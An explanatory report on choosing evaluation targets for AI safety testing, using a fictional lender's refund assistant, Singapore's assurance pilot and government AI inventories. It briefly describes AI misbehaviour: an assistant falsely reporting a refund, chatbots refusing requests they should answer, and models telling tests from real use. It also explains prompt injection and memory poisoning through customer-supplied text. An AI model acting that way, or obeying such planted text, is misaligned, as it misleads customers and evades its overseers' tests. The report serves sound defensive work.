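# How companies and regulators choose which deployed AI systems are tested for safety

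## What an evaluation target is and who takes part in choosing it

Companies test some of their AI systems thoroughly for safety and others lightly or not at all. An evaluation target is the model or system that someone has decided to test. Choosing the target is a separate job that comes before designing the test. A company has to know which AI systems it runs, work out which could do the most harm, check what the law requires, and then spend a limited testing budget. Software suppliers, regulators and outside testers can all influence the choice.

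A fictional lender uses an AI assistant to answer customers' written questions. The assistant's language model (software that has learned from large amounts of text how to produce text) comes from an AI developer. A vendor built a customer-service product around that model and sold it to the lender. The lender connected the product to its own refund tool, so the assistant can refund a customer's late fee without an employee reviewing the case.

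This deployment has five possible evaluation targets, and someone has to choose among them. The developer can test the language model by itself. The vendor can test its product with the settings it ships. The lender can test the refund tool as ordinary software, the assistant and the tool together, or the whole arrangement, including the staff who step in when a refund goes wrong. How far a good result on one target carries over to another is a separate question.

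None of the three companies is well placed to choose the evaluation target alone. According to the *Proposed Zero Draft for a Standard on AI Testing* (2025), an outline from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a model's developer understands the model deeply but is unlikely to know how resellers, service providers and end users will use it. The end user knows the requirements and the setting but lacks the developer's technical insight.

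### The thing under test and the result it must reach

People use the word "target" for two different things. The NIST outline defines evaluating as determining whether, or how far, an "evaluation target" meets a set of criteria, so the target is the thing being examined, separate from the criteria. In *NIST Is Offering a New AI Evaluation Framework, Not Another Compliance Checklist*, the risk consultant Larry Marks (2026) uses "target" to mean a score when he cites Goodhart's law, the observation that a measure can stop being a good measure once it becomes a target. IT security has used both senses for years. ISO (2022), the international standards body, makes the "Target of Evaluation" a core concept in its standard for evaluating the security of IT products. A University of Florida glossary of the same field defines this as the product under evaluation, and a "Security Target" as the set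 of requirements that evaluators hold it to.

An evaluation target is the model or system being tested. It is distinct from the acceptance threshold, which is the result the model or system must reach before a company deploys it or keeps it in use.

For the lender, the target might be the assistant as it ran on 1 March, with the refund tool connected. The threshold might be that it never pays anyone except the account holder and makes no more mistaken refunds than the human staff made last year. Both conditions follow advice in *How should evaluators test AI systems (as opposed to models)?* (2026), from Singapore's AI safety institute. The paper recommends that evaluators name the failures that are unacceptable however well the system does otherwise. Where an absolute limit is hard to define, they can compare the system with its earlier versions, human performance or similar systems.

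The lender can change the threshold or the target independently. It could tighten the threshold and leave the target alone. It could also keep the threshold but switch the target to the vendor's product without a refund tool, which would easily pass because it cannot pay anyone. A manager who hears that the assistant "met its target" cannot tell these situations apart, so Marks would have management ask "what exactly passed?"

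A product name is not enough of an answer. Kalkar, Chowdhury and colleagues (2026), in *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations*, a paper on outside bodies that would check AI systems against set requirements, list what evaluators should write down about the "evaluation boundary" of a test. For the lender's assistant, the record would contain:

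- the versions of the model and of the vendor's product, and the connection to the refund tool;
- what the assistant may do (refund late fees, say) and what it may not do (settle loan disputes);
- who uses it, whom its decisions affect, and which staff can overrule it;
- the customer data and other inputs that shape its answers;
- the controls that the test covered, such as a cap on the size of a refund;
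- whatever the evaluators left out, and how that limits their conclusion.

Kalkar and colleagues would apply any finding only within that boundary and have evaluators reassess when a new version of the model goes into use. *Evaluate*, part of an Australian Government standard for its agencies, likewise ties formal testing to a formally versioned "system under test", another name for the evaluation target. The version matters a lot in the lender's case because the vendor can update its product between the test and the day a manager reads the report.

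### Models, systems, agents and the companies behind them

This report relies throughout on the difference between a model and a system, which official documents have not drawn very clearly. Sun, Parker and colleagues (2026), in *Defining AI Models and AI Systems*, searched the academic literature and more than 80 regulatory, standards and policy documents. They found 83 definitions of "AI system" and related terms but only 43 of "AI model" and related terms, and many of the model definitions describe a model only by its relation to a system. This vagueness matters in practice because laws give different duties to suppliers of models and suppliers of systems.

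Sun and colleagues propose a usable distinction between a model and a system. A model is a set of trained parameters, the numbers that training adjusts, together with the architecture needed to run them. A system is one or more models plus an interface for inputs and outputs and the configuration that connects the parts. Because training changes a model's parameters, which usually stay fixed once the model is in use, Sun and colleagues classify borderline components by whether they contain trained parameters. Suppose the vendor has written standing instructions (a "system prompt") that tell the assistant to be polite and to stick to the lender's products. Those instructions can change the assistant's behaviour a great deal, but they contain no trained parameters, so they belong to the system rather than the model. The database of fee rules that the assistant consults before it answers also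 belongs to the system.

Under the European Commission's guidance on the EU's AI Act, a model similarly becomes a system only with further components, such as a user interface. For safety testing, it helps to define the system a little more broadly, as the whole product in use. That includes the model with its instructions, data sources, tools and filters, as well as its users and the procedures around it. If the lender's staff check every refund above a certain amount, that check helps keep the system safe, and a test that leaves it out evaluates a different target.

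The lender's language model is a general-purpose model, which can serve many tasks and which companies build into many products. The lender may well use it in a second tool that drafts internal emails. Kalkar and colleagues give a similar example, in which one model both screens job applicants and drafts emails, and only the screening may call for an independent evaluation. A company can therefore have several possible evaluation targets that share one model but have very different stakes.

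The assistant is also an agent, an AI system that takes actions through tools rather than only producing text or scores. It became one when the lender connected the refund tool. Singapore AISI uses a nearly identical case to show why the change matters. A customer-service chatbot that makes things up may invent a refund policy, while a more autonomous system may process the wrong refund or tell the customer it has taken an action when it has not.

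The developer trains the model, the vendor builds and sells a product based on it, and the deployer uses the product in its own operations. The lender is the deployer, though it also built one part of the system, the refund tool. Legal texts divide the roles a little differently. Under the AI Act's definitions, which appear on the European Commission's *Article 3* page, "provider" can mean the company that puts either a general-purpose model or a finished system on the market. The vendor in this case would be a "downstream provider" because it builds its system around a model. "Deployer" means nearly the same in the Act as it does here. The European Commission's *Scope and objectives* page gives the example of a bank that uses a CV-screening tool, where the bank is the deployer and the tool's maker is the provider.

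Others also have a stake in the choice. A third-party evaluator tests another organisation's system, and a regulator may require a company to test a certain kind of system or may examine one itself. Xia and Zhu (2024), in *An AI System Evaluation Framework for Advancing AI Safety*, also count "affected entities", the people and organisations affected by an AI system's decisions whether or not they use it. Xia and Zhu warn that AI makers tend to leave out other parties, such as deployers, when they run evaluations internally. Law and contracts determine how duties are divided among these parties.

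### Testing, auditing and monitoring

A safety evaluation is a planned test of whether a model or system behaves in harmful or unacceptable ways. For example, the lender's testers might pose as customers and try to persuade the assistant to grant refunds it should refuse. An audit is an independent check of a system, or of an organisation's practices, against stated criteria, such as whether the lender tested the assistant as its own policy requires. Continuous monitoring is the repeated measurement of a system in real use, such as a daily count of refunds that staff later had to reverse.

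The three are easy to confuse, partly because the terms are not yet settled. NIST's *The TEVV-Athlon Framework for Evaluating AI Systems* (2026) is a draft method for building assessments around an organisation's own objectives. With it, NIST asked for comments until October 2026 on how to define testing, evaluation, validation and verification.

Monitoring cannot replace the choice of targets, because a company with many systems also has to choose what to monitor. Rao, Keller and colleagues (2026), in *Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems*, explain that monitoring is necessary because tests before release mostly take place in controlled settings, which cannot reproduce everything that happens in real use. They list who should monitor deployed systems and what they should monitor as open questions.

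### From 50 systems to a handful of tests

The fictional lender has 50 AI systems on its list, including the refund assistant. Others score loan applications, flag suspicious payments, screen job applicants, summarise meetings and draft emails. The lender has the staff and money to test only a handful of them thoroughly.

Guides to safety evaluation often start after the target has been chosen. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, divides the design of an evaluation into deciding what to measure, how to measure it and what the results mean, which assumes that someone has already chosen the target. In the lender's case, choosing the target takes a series of earlier decisions.

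Leaving a system untested can be the right decision. Kalkar and colleagues recommend that companies ask whether a tool needs evaluation at all in its specific use before they bring in an outside evaluator. For the email drafter, the answer may well be no. But a system can also drop out at any stage without anyone having decided that it doesn't need evaluation.

The lender first has to decide what to test: the model, the vendor's product, or the assistant with its refund tool. If it accepts the vendor's test report, and the vendor ran its tests without a refund tool, nobody will have tested the payments, even though neither company concluded that they were safe.

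The lender also needs to know which systems exist, because it cannot choose to test a system it does not know about. Its list of AI systems, or inventory, has 50 entries that record each system's purpose and owner, but the lender may be running more than 50. For example, a branch office may have switched on an AI feature in software that the lender bought years ago.

Next the lender ranks the systems it has found by how much harm a failure could do and sorts them into risk tiers, which determine how much testing each system receives. Suppose a manager correctly put the assistant in the lowest tier two years ago, when it only told customers the opening hours. The lender later added the refund tool, but nobody updated the form, so the assistant is still in the lowest tier.

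Legal requirements do not follow this ranking. A law may require an assessment of the tool that screens job applicants but have no rule about refunds. Sometimes the company itself decides whether a legal category applies to its system, which is called self-classification. Either way, the compliance file lists the refund assistant as "not covered", and a later reader can easily take that to mean somebody checked the assistant.

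The lender usually has more candidates left than its budget allows it to test, so it picks some for this year and postpones the rest. A system that falls just below the cutoff every year is never tested, even if each postponement was sensible on its own. Evaluation results also hold only for a time, as NIST notes, so the lender needs re-evaluation triggers, which are events, such as a model update or an incident, after which it must test a system again. If the vendor replaces the model without telling the lender, the lender will keep relying on a test of a system it no longer runs.

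Someone must have the authority to decide at each of these stages, and it is often unclear who does. Kalkar and colleagues argue that the companies that build general-purpose models largely control what evaluators assess, who runs the tests and what the public learns of the results. The lender has more control over its own assistant than over the model inside it, but it can use that control only if it knows the choice is its to make. The developer has tested the model, the vendor has tested the product, and the lender has both reports on file. Each company can sincerely believe that one of the others tested whether the assistant could be talked into a refund it should refuse, even if none of them did.

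## Testing the model or testing the deployed system

Even if the developer's report on the lender's language model is accurate, the assistant built on that model can still pay refunds it shouldn't. Each part the vendor and the lender add around the model can cause a failure the developer could not have found, or prevent one it did find.

McDermid, Jia and Habli (2025) call these two kinds of work "upstream" and "downstream" safety in *Upstream and Downstream AI Safety*. Upstream safety covers concerns that don't depend on any one application, such as whether a model will explain how to make a bomb. Downstream safety is the older engineering practice of assessing a system where people use it, such as a self-driving car on particular roads in particular weather.

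### How a model's failures change inside a system

The chatbot that invents a refund policy and the agent that pays the wrong refund could both run on the same model. Singapore AISI notes that the model, used by itself, might only invent a historical fact. The failures differ because of what surrounds the model. Adding the parts of the lender's assistant one at a time shows how each part changes what can go wrong.

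Suppose a customer asks the bare model whether the lender refunds late fees. The model doesn't have the lender's rules, so it may invent a plausible policy. The vendor can reduce this risk by instructing the assistant to answer fee questions only from the lender's documents. But if the vendor also instructs it to settle every complaint in one conversation, that may make it more likely to promise refunds that no rule allows.

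Next the vendor connects the database of fee rules, and the assistant starts to quote real policies. If nobody has deleted an old fee schedule, the assistant will quote that too, and the customer will get a wrong answer even though the model worked correctly. Attackers can also hide instructions in material the system will read, which is called indirect prompt injection. For example, a customer's uploaded letter could contain a line telling the assistant to approve a refund. The *Starter Kit for Testing LLM-Based Applications for Safety and Reliability* (2026), voluntary guidance from Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA), includes tests for these attacks.

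Filters can block such a line before it reaches the model, or a forbidden promise before it reaches the customer. They can also block legitimate messages. A filter that treats every mention of debt as sensitive would turn away customers in arrears, who may need the assistant most.

The refund tool makes mistakes more expensive, because an error in what the model writes can now lead to a wrong payment. The tool itself can also fail. Singapore AISI warns that a tool may return garbled output or be unavailable, and the assistant might then report a refund that never went through. But the lender can control the tool more strictly than the rest of the system, because ordinary code can reject any refund larger than the fee the customer paid, whatever the model writes.

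Memory can also make the assistant safer or less safe. A record of earlier conversations can keep it from refunding the same fee twice, but a customer could plant a false claim in one conversation ("your manager approved this") and rely on it in the next.

The people involved also matter, because an employee who knows the fee rules will ignore a wrong answer that a customer would act on. *Safe for Whom?* (2025) criticises safety evaluations for mostly testing isolated prompts and responses, when safety in practice depends on who is using the system and why. The lender's staff can catch a bad refund before it goes out, provided they read the cases and don't approve them by habit.

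Testing every part separately would not show that the whole system is safe either. In Xia and Zhu's example of a car's parking system, a good score for the model that recognises objects does not mean the car is safe, because the car also has to manoeuvre precisely and avoid obstacles.

### The case for testing the system

Narayanan and Kapoor (2024) argue in *AI safety is not a model property* that most safety questions can't be answered without specifying a context. They give the example of phishing, where the malicious part is usually the web page or attachment that the email leads to, which the model has no access to. To reliably refuse to write phishing emails, a model would have to refuse to write any emails, including honest marketing. Better training would not help, because the missing information is outside the model.

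The lender's assistant has the same problem. "Please refund the fee on my account" is a reasonable message from the account holder and attempted fraud from anyone else. The model cannot tell from the words who sent them, so the lender's login system has to verify the sender. Narayanan and Kapoor therefore want most defences against misuse to sit outside models, as email scanners and lists of blocked web addresses do for phishing.

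Narayanan and Kapoor's argument is narrower than their essay's title. It is mainly about misuse, and they think it applies less strongly to many other failures, such as bias and accidents. They also accept that some material, such as AI-generated child sexual abuse images, is harmful however it is used, so models should refuse to produce it. Their qualified position is fairly close to that of *AI safety is sometimes a model property*, a reply that accepts several of their points but objects to blanket statements, on the grounds that some safety measures belong in the model and others in the system or its setting.

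Vishwarupe, Flechais and colleagues (2026), in *Deployment-Relevant Alignment Cannot Be Inferred from Model-Level Evaluation Alone*, make a narrower claim about evidence. Their subject is alignment, roughly whether an AI behaves as the people relying on it intend. They write the behaviour of a deployed system as

$$B = f(M, S, C)$$

where $M$ is the model, $S$ is the "scaffolding" around it (instructions, memory, retrieved documents, interface and tools), and $C$ is the context (users, type of task and human oversight). Imagine two medical assistants that use an identical model. One answers a question about a drug interaction immediately. The other must first ask about the patient's history, medications and allergies. The two behave differently, yet any test of the model alone gives the same result for both. So a test of $M$ cannot determine $B$ unless $S$ and $C$ are fixed or make no difference.

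This follows from logic alone, so it would hold even if every model test were excellent. Whether it matters in practice depends on what current tests leave out and how much the scaffolding changes behaviour. Vishwarupe and colleagues ran a study on each question.

For the first, they audited eleven benchmarks, which are standard sets of test tasks with a scoring method. Ten were influential alignment benchmarks, and the eleventh, which tests AI judges, served as a control. Two outside coders read the papers and documentation and scored each benchmark from 0 to 2 on eight things it might measure. These included how a model handles vague requests, whether users can steer how it reaches an answer, whether it helps them check that answer, and whether the test reflects a realistic workflow. The coders agreed on 81 of 88 scores. Their Cohen's kappa, which corrects for agreement by chance, was 0.85,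 where 1 is perfect agreement.

None of the eleven benchmarks measured whether a model helps users check its answers, and only τ-bench earned even partial credit for user control. Four benchmarks focused on interaction, but each covered a different part of it. The coders then scored five more well-known benchmarks, which brought the overall kappa to 0.87. All sixteen scored zero on helping users check answers, and all but τ-bench scored zero on user control. One of those zeros was a judgement call. One coder had given the benchmark HELM partial credit for its explanation metrics, but the coders settled on zero because those metrics serve researchers rather than users.

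The audit shows what benchmarks omit, but it doesn't show that deployed systems fail in those areas. Vishwarupe and colleagues took their eight categories largely from research on how people interact with computers, and they concede that another field's categories would have produced a different audit. Still, the gaps matter in practice. The lender would want to know whether its assistant shows the fee rule behind an answer so that a customer or employee can check it, and none of the sixteen benchmarks measures this.

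The second study changed the scaffolding and kept the models fixed. Vishwarupe and colleagues gave three models 15 medical, legal and technical prompts under four sets of instructions, which produced 180 transcripts. One set was plain. The others told the model to ask clarifying questions first, to propose a plan and wait for approval, or to state its confidence and assumptions and suggest ways to check the answer. Twelve of the prompts left out information the model needed, and the other three were complete and served as controls. Two coders scored the transcripts without knowing which instructions the model had received.

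On the incomplete prompts, the checking instructions raised Claude Opus 4.7's average score for helping users verify an answer from 0.42 to the maximum of 2.00 across twelve transcripts. GPT-4o averaged 0.33 under all four sets of instructions. Llama 4 Scout did best with the plain instructions (1.25) and scored only 0.50 with the ones meant to help, though the differences between its averages could be due to chance. A vendor that copies a safety instruction into a product built on a different model therefore can't assume it will still work.

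The experiment was small, with twelve incomplete prompts per model for each set of instructions. It changed only the instructions, so it can't show how tools, retrieved documents or real customers would affect the scores. The results also fit poorly with a rule that Vishwarupe and colleagues propose, under which evidence about a model gives only an upper bound for claims about a system. Claude scored 0.42 with plain instructions and 2.00 with better ones, so a system can score higher than the model does with plain instructions, as well as lower. A mediocre model report is therefore a reason for the lender to test the assistant, but not necessarily to reject it.

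### The case for testing the model

The lender has 50 AI systems, while the developer's model may be running inside thousands of products at other companies, with new ones appearing every day. Nobody could find all of those products, let alone test them, but one thorough test of the model gives information about all of them.

This matters most for dangerous capabilities, such as the ability to break into computers or help someone make a weapon. Such a capability is in the model's trained parameters, so it is present in every product that uses the model. One vendor's filter may hide it, but another vendor may leave the filter out, or a user may find a way around it. If tests of the lender's assistant found no problems, the next company would still learn almost nothing about the danger. The lender's testers also have no reason to look for such capabilities, since their job is to find bad refunds,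 and they probably know nothing about biology.

Unlike a deployer, the developer can also respond to what it finds by retraining the model, adding safeguards for every customer or holding back the release. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) describes how several companies added safeguards to new models in 2025 because tests before release could not rule out that the models would help novices develop biological weapons. Policymakers who attach duties to models trained with very large amounts of computing power rely on similar reasoning.

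Model tests are also easier to repeat and compare. Vishwarupe and colleagues accept this, though they think the field has too often preferred comparable results to relevant ones. Singapore AISI lists comparing results across deployments as an open problem in system testing.

A much larger experiment gives model testing some further support. Gringras (2026), in *Safety Under Scaffolding*, ran six models through four safety benchmarks, first with direct questions and then inside three kinds of scaffolding, for 60,112 scored evaluations. In "ReAct" scaffolding, a model alternates between reasoning and taking actions, and in "multi-agent" scaffolding, several model instances work on the answer. On average, each of these two lowered the measured safety score by only 0.8 percentage points, within the 2-point margin that Gringras had set in advance for calling two results equivalent. If all scaffolding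 had such a small effect, a model's score would be a decent guide to an average system.

The third design, "map-reduce", splits a question into pieces, gives them to separate copies of the model and combines the answers. It lowered the average score by 7.3 points, partly because the splitting step usually dropped the answer options from multiple-choice questions, so the copies answered them as open-ended questions. In a separate comparison, switching from multiple-choice to open-ended questions changed safety scores by about 5 to 20 points, partly because the two formats need different scoring methods. Some of the 7.3-point drop may therefore come from the measurement rather than from less safe behaviour.

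Averages also hid large differences between models. On a benchmark for sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear), map-reduce lowered Claude Opus 4.6's score by 16.8 points and raised Llama 4's by 18.8. Gringras concludes that each configuration needs its own test. The results call for some caution because Gringras built the testing software mainly with Claude Opus 4.6, one of the six models under test, and Gringras asks for an independent team to repeat the work. Still, the results fit a sensible division of labour, in which model scores may be good enough for a rough comparison of many models, while a company deciding whether to launch a particular product needs results for that product.

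Developers can also make their model tests more like real use. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (2026) describes a method in which testers take real conversations from earlier deployments, remove identifying details, have the new model write the next reply and check the results. Real users have already supplied the situations, so the testers don't have to think of every possible failure in advance. Conversations involving tools are the hardest to replay faithfully, since testers may have to rebuild whatever the tool could see or change at the time. For the lender, that would mean recreating the customer's account as it stood before the refund.

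Even so, *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) reports consistent gaps between agents' benchmark results and their reliability on real tasks. Bengio and colleagues add that models have become more likely to distinguish tests from real deployment, so tests before release may miss dangerous capabilities. System tests also have this problem, because a model that recognises an artificial customer in the developer's laboratory may recognise one in the lender's test environment too.

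### Why a reported score can be close to a maximum

Nobody can test a model with nothing around it. At the very least, someone has to write a prompt and choose a method for turning the model's word probabilities into text. Developers often put a lot of work into these choices before they publish scores for what a model can do. The published number is then roughly the best result over all the systems that someone could build on the model:

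$$\phi_{\text{reported}}(m) \approx \max_{s \in S(m)} \phi(s)$$

Here $m$ is the model, $S(m)$ is the set of systems that someone could build on it within the rules of the test, and $\phi(s)$ is the score of one such system $s$. The rules of a mathematics test, for example, might forbid calculators.

Suppose a developer tests how accurately its model calculates late fees. The model gets 70% right when it answers at once, 85% when it works step by step and 98% when it also has a calculator, so the developer reports 98%. The lender's vendor has switched off step-by-step working to save money and has not added a calculator, so the lender's assistant gets only 70% right, even though the developer's figure is correct. Because the developer reported only the highest score, the lender can't tell from it how much worse the model does in other setups, or which of those setups resembles its own.

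Tests for dangerous capabilities deliberately use a maximum. Evaluators look for the prompts and tools that bring out the worst a model can do, so $\phi(s)$ now measures harm. If even the worst system they can build is harmless, that is evidence that every product within the range they searched is harmless too. If they find something dangerous, they have shown that one system can do it, but they have learned little about how often an ordinary product would.

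However, evaluators try only some of the possible systems, so the true maximum may be higher than the one they report. The developer also never had access to the lender's refund tool, so none of the systems it tested could pay a refund to the wrong person.

The formula also doesn't describe every published score. Gringras notes that the safety benchmarks in developers' reports mostly come from questioning the model directly, without scaffolding. Each score covers one plain configuration, and a real product could score higher or lower. Before relying on a number, the lender should find out whether the developer looked for the best case, looked for the worst case, or ran one standard set-up.

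### What happened when Singapore had deployed applications tested

Singapore has tried system testing on working products. In February 2025 the AI Verify Foundation, a non-profit subsidiary of IMDA, launched the Global AI Assurance Pilot. The pilot paired 17 organisations that had built or deployed AI applications with 16 specialist testing firms, according to the foundation's *Assurance Pilot Main Report* (2025). Some pairs found each other, and the foundation introduced the rest.

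To qualify, an application had to use a large language model or a similar one that also handles images or sound, and it had to be live or in preparation for launch. An outside firm had to run technical tests on the whole application, not just the model. None of these conditions concerned how much harm a failure could do. Sixteen of the 17 applications were live, though seven of those were in beta or open only to selected users. Twelve served the organisation's own staff, twelve had a person involved in the workflow, and only three used a model to direct an agent's work. The lender's assistant, which serves the public and pays refunds without review, would have been unusual among them.

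The organisations worried most about inaccurate answers, breaches of rules specific to their use, and harmful content. Testers rarely used ready-made benchmarks, except to check for harmful content in public-facing applications. They mostly needed data specific to the application, but few organisations had enough historical data, so several testers generated realistic examples.

The individual tests show why ready-made data did not fit. Changi Airport's visitor chatbot could fail by being too cautious, so its testers measured how many of the requests it refused should have been answered. That measurement requires a definition of the chatbot's job, which no model developer could supply. Standard Chartered's tool drafts emails from bank staff to wealthy clients, and the bank's concerns included rules on investment advice. PwC measured how often the drafts contradicted facts or included invented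 ones, and how much the drafts varied for the same input. For a recruitment tool from MIND Interview, the testers compared outcomes by sex, race and the combination of the two.

Some applications needed checks on their intermediate steps as well as their final answers. The testers of an investment research assistant also scored its search step separately, which helps locate errors. The foundation recommends this kind of check for complex applications and considers it necessary for agents. Human reviewers and AI judges each helped assess 13 or 14 of the 17 applications, so even the automated tests took a lot of expert time.

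The pilot can't show how safe the applications were, because the foundation and IMDA chose not to see the test results. Their report therefore contains no failure rates and no comparison with the developers' model tests. It is good evidence of what system testers had to do for themselves, but not of how many failures a model test would have missed.

The pilot led to a permanent programme in July 2025. Under the entry rules in IMDA and AI Verify Foundation's *Global AI Assurance Sandbox* (2025), an application must also offer the organisers something new to learn from, such as a different industry, a different type of risk, or the use of agents. This is a sensible way to choose evaluation targets for research, but a company that wanted to reduce harm would choose differently. AI Verify Foundation assesses each submission and introduces deployers to testers, who agree terms between themselves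 and aim to finish testing within three months. Results stay confidential, and participants can exclude regulators and do not receive a certificate.

By May 2026 the Sandbox had supported tests of 30 applications from 14 sectors, according to AI Verify Foundation's *Recap of AI Assurance Exchange, ISE and ATxSummit 2026*. One was a hospital chatbot that answers junior doctors' questions about treatment and dosing. Another was a Thai company's internal chatbot, which testers tried in Thai, English, a mixture of the two, and Thai written in Roman letters. Companies can't simply copy guardrails from one setting to another, according to lessons from an earlier Sandbox event in the foundation's *AI assurance reflections, insights and readiness for 2026*. Martin Saerbeck of the testing firm AIQURIS found that choosing the tests and interpreting them was harder than running them.

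IMDA's Starter Kit sets out a procedure based on this experience. A company first identifies the risks that apply and sets its thresholds. It then tests the finished application from the outside, as a user would encounter it, and examines individual components if the results are poor. For example, if the lender's assistant wrongly approves a refund, testers would check whether it retrieved the wrong rule or whether a filter let through a hidden instruction.

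For agents, Singapore AISI recommends a test environment that reproduces the real tools and memory but is isolated from live systems. The lender could build a copy of its refund tool with fake accounts. After each conversation, testers would compare the account balance with the assistant's reply.

### What a deployer can reuse and what it must test itself

IMDA also sorts risks by whether a public benchmark can help test for them. It lists benchmarks for harmful content and prompt attacks, though those for attacks may need adapting. It lists none for biased decisions or leaks of private data, because these risks depend too much on what the application decides and which records it can access. The table below applies the same approach to the lender's assistant. Its middle column assumes that the developer tested the same model version the assistant uses.

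| Risk or question | Model-level evidence the lender can reuse | Evidence the lender must produce |
|---|---|---|
| Dangerous capabilities, such as help with weapons | The developer's worst-case tests, within the range of systems they covered | A check on whether the assistant's own tools or data add a new danger |
| Harmful content | Results from public benchmarks, as a starting point | Tests with the real filters, in customers' languages, including how often the assistant refuses reasonable requests |
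| Prompt attacks | Known attack methods and the model's resistance to them | Attacks through the chat and through uploaded letters, aimed at winning a refund |
| Wrong answers | General accuracy scores, for a shortlist of models | Answers checked against the current fee rules, with a separate check on which rule the assistant retrieved |
| Unfair decisions | Very little; general bias scores may suggest what to look for | A comparison of refund decisions across groups of customers, using the lender's own definition of fairness |
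| Leaks of private data | Public collections of prompts that try to extract data | Attempts to obtain other customers' records or the assistant's instructions |
| Wrong payments | Scores for tool use, for a comparison of models | Trial refunds on imaginary accounts, with balances checked against what the assistant told the customer |
| Human oversight | None | A trial of whether staff notice and stop bad refunds |

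## Listing the AI systems a company uses

The lender can run these tests only on systems it knows it has. If a system is missing from the inventory, nobody ranks it, checks which laws apply to it or records a reason for leaving it untested.

A missing entry also hides judgements that readers of the inventory might dispute. The US Small Business Administration (SBA) piloted a model to detect fraud in pandemic assistance loans. According to FedScoop's *SBA gets another push to step up its AI game* (2026), the agency's inspector general found that the pilot was not in the SBA's inventory. The inspector general believed the pilot met the federal definition of a high-impact use, which requires extra safeguards. SBA managers thought it did not, even though the model might flag people's loans as fraudulent.

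### Where to look

The simplest method is to ask each department which AI systems it uses. Staff know what they use a tool for, which is hard to learn any other way. But they may not realise that a product contains AI, or they may prefer not to mention a tool that nobody approved. The inspector general of the US Department of Agriculture could not verify that the department's list of 82 AI uses in operation was complete, because it relied entirely on an annual request for staff to report their own systems (USDA OIG, *Cybersecurity of Artificial Intelligence Technology at USDA*, 2026). The department has since agreed to add an AI checklist to its IT purchases, so that buyers confirm a use is on the list.

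Purchasing records can reveal systems that staff did not declare. The audit office of the US Congress (GAO, 2026) reviewed the list of AI uses kept by the Internal Revenue Service (IRS), the federal tax agency. About 80% of those uses involved some contracting, but as of May 2025 the IRS had not searched its existing contracts for more. Procurement officials warned that a keyword search could miss some, because contracts tend to describe the result the agency wants and may not mention AI. An official who had tried such searches still thought they were feasible. GAO suggested that procurement staff choose the search terms with the AI governance team and check the most likely matches by hand.

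Free tools may leave no purchasing record, but they often leave traces in network and software logs. The lender's IT staff could look for browser extensions, sign-ins with work accounts and traffic to known AI services. Logs usually show that someone used a service but not why, and they miss anything staff do on their own phones. They may also miss AI inside other software. For example, traffic from an AI feature added to the payroll product may look like any other payroll traffic.

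For those features, the lender has to ask its vendors, because it may not otherwise know that they use AI. IRS officials, for example, did not know that ID.me, a contractor that verifies taxpayers' identities, was using it. A questionnaire can cover whether a product uses AI, which model it runs on, what data it sends to that model and how the vendor will announce changes. The lender may also need a contract that requires vendors to keep their answers up to date. APRA (2026), Australia's regulator of banks, insurers and pension funds, reviewed a group of large firms in late 2025. According to IDM's *APRA Threatens Action Over AI Governance Failures*, the firms' contracts often gave them no right to audit the vendor or to be told about model updates.

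Each method misses different systems, so the lender should compare the results and follow up any system that appears in only one. It may be an unapproved tool if it appears only in the logs, or a tool people have stopped using if it appears only in the declarations.

### What an entry should record

"Customer chatbot, bought from a vendor" is enough to show that the refund assistant exists, but not enough to decide whether or how to test it. A more useful entry would record the following:

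| Field | Entry for the refund assistant | What the lender can decide with it |
|---|---|---|
| Purpose | Answers customers' questions and refunds late fees | How much harm a failure could do |
| Owner | Head of customer service | Whom to ask about the system, and who must report changes |
| Model and version | The developer's model and the vendor's product, each with a version number | Whether an earlier test still applies |
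| Data | Account records, fee rules and customers' uploaded letters | Whether to test for privacy leaks and hidden instructions |
| Permitted actions | May refund a late fee without review; may not change a loan | Whether to test for wrong payments |
| People affected | Everyone with an account, including customers in arrears | Which groups' results to compare |

Federal agencies fill in a similar form under the White House budget office's *Guidance on 2025 Agency Artificial Intelligence Reporting* (OMB, 2025). Agencies report a contact address, the problem the AI is meant to solve, its outputs, its vendor, the data behind it and whether they consider the use high-impact. But the form has no separate field for the model's version or the actions the system may take. A reader can't tell whether an old test covered the version now in use, and may have to guess whether the system only gives advice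 or also acts on it.

A good inventory form doesn't help if people leave much of it blank. GAO found at least one quality problem in 62 entries of the IRS inventory, which listed 126 active uses in June 2025. Nearly 10% of the uses had no status or stage of development, so a reader could not tell whether they were in operation. After losing over three-quarters of its staff, the IRS inventory team had begun to accept entries with only a name, a contact and a business unit. Officials preferred a partial entry to none. That seems right as a first step, since the team can at least contact the owner, but someone still has to complete the entry before anyone can rank the system.

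### AI that is easy to miss

The lender might buy a personnel system to store job applications and later find that the vendor has added AI that ranks them. OMB tells agencies to list AI inside other products, including third-party products. To keep the work manageable, it lets them report 20 common uses collectively, such as drafting documents, transcribing meetings and unlocking a phone with face recognition. Agencies must still list any high-impact use individually.

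This is a sensible compromise, but it depends on someone noticing when the company starts using a routine tool for something more serious. If the lender uses its meeting summariser in a disciplinary hearing, for example, an employee could lose their job because of a mistake in the summary.

Staff also use AI tools without approval, often called "shadow AI". An employee might paste a customer's letter into a free chatbot for help with a reply. According to IDM, APRA found that firms mostly relied on written policies or on detecting such use afterwards, rather than on technical restrictions to prevent it. A written ban can make the inventory worse if employees hide the tools they use and managers conclude there is nothing to list. The lender may learn more if it lets staff declare unapproved tools without punishment.

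Agents that employees build themselves are even harder to find through purchasing records. Some office software lets a user create an agent by describing a task in ordinary language and connecting it to email or files. Suppose a loan officer builds one that reads incoming applications and emails applicants about missing documents. The lender has bought nothing new, and the office software is already in its inventory. A good rule might be to require an inventory entry before an agent can read customer records, send messages outside the company or change anything in another system. Listing every other experiment too would be a lot of work for little benefit.

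A list of products would also hide how many different ways people use the same product. Government Executive's *Agencies report over 3,000 AI use cases in 2025* (2026) counted 102 federal uses that ran on a version of Microsoft's Copilot assistant. A tester choosing among those uses would need an inventory that lists each one separately.

### When to split or merge entries

Suppose the lender puts its refund assistant and its email drafter into one entry because they share a model. Testers could then evaluate only the email drafter, find no serious problems and mark the whole entry as tested. With separate entries, the lender can test the assistant thoroughly and the drafter lightly. It should still record the shared model in both entries so it can find every affected system when the developer changes that model.

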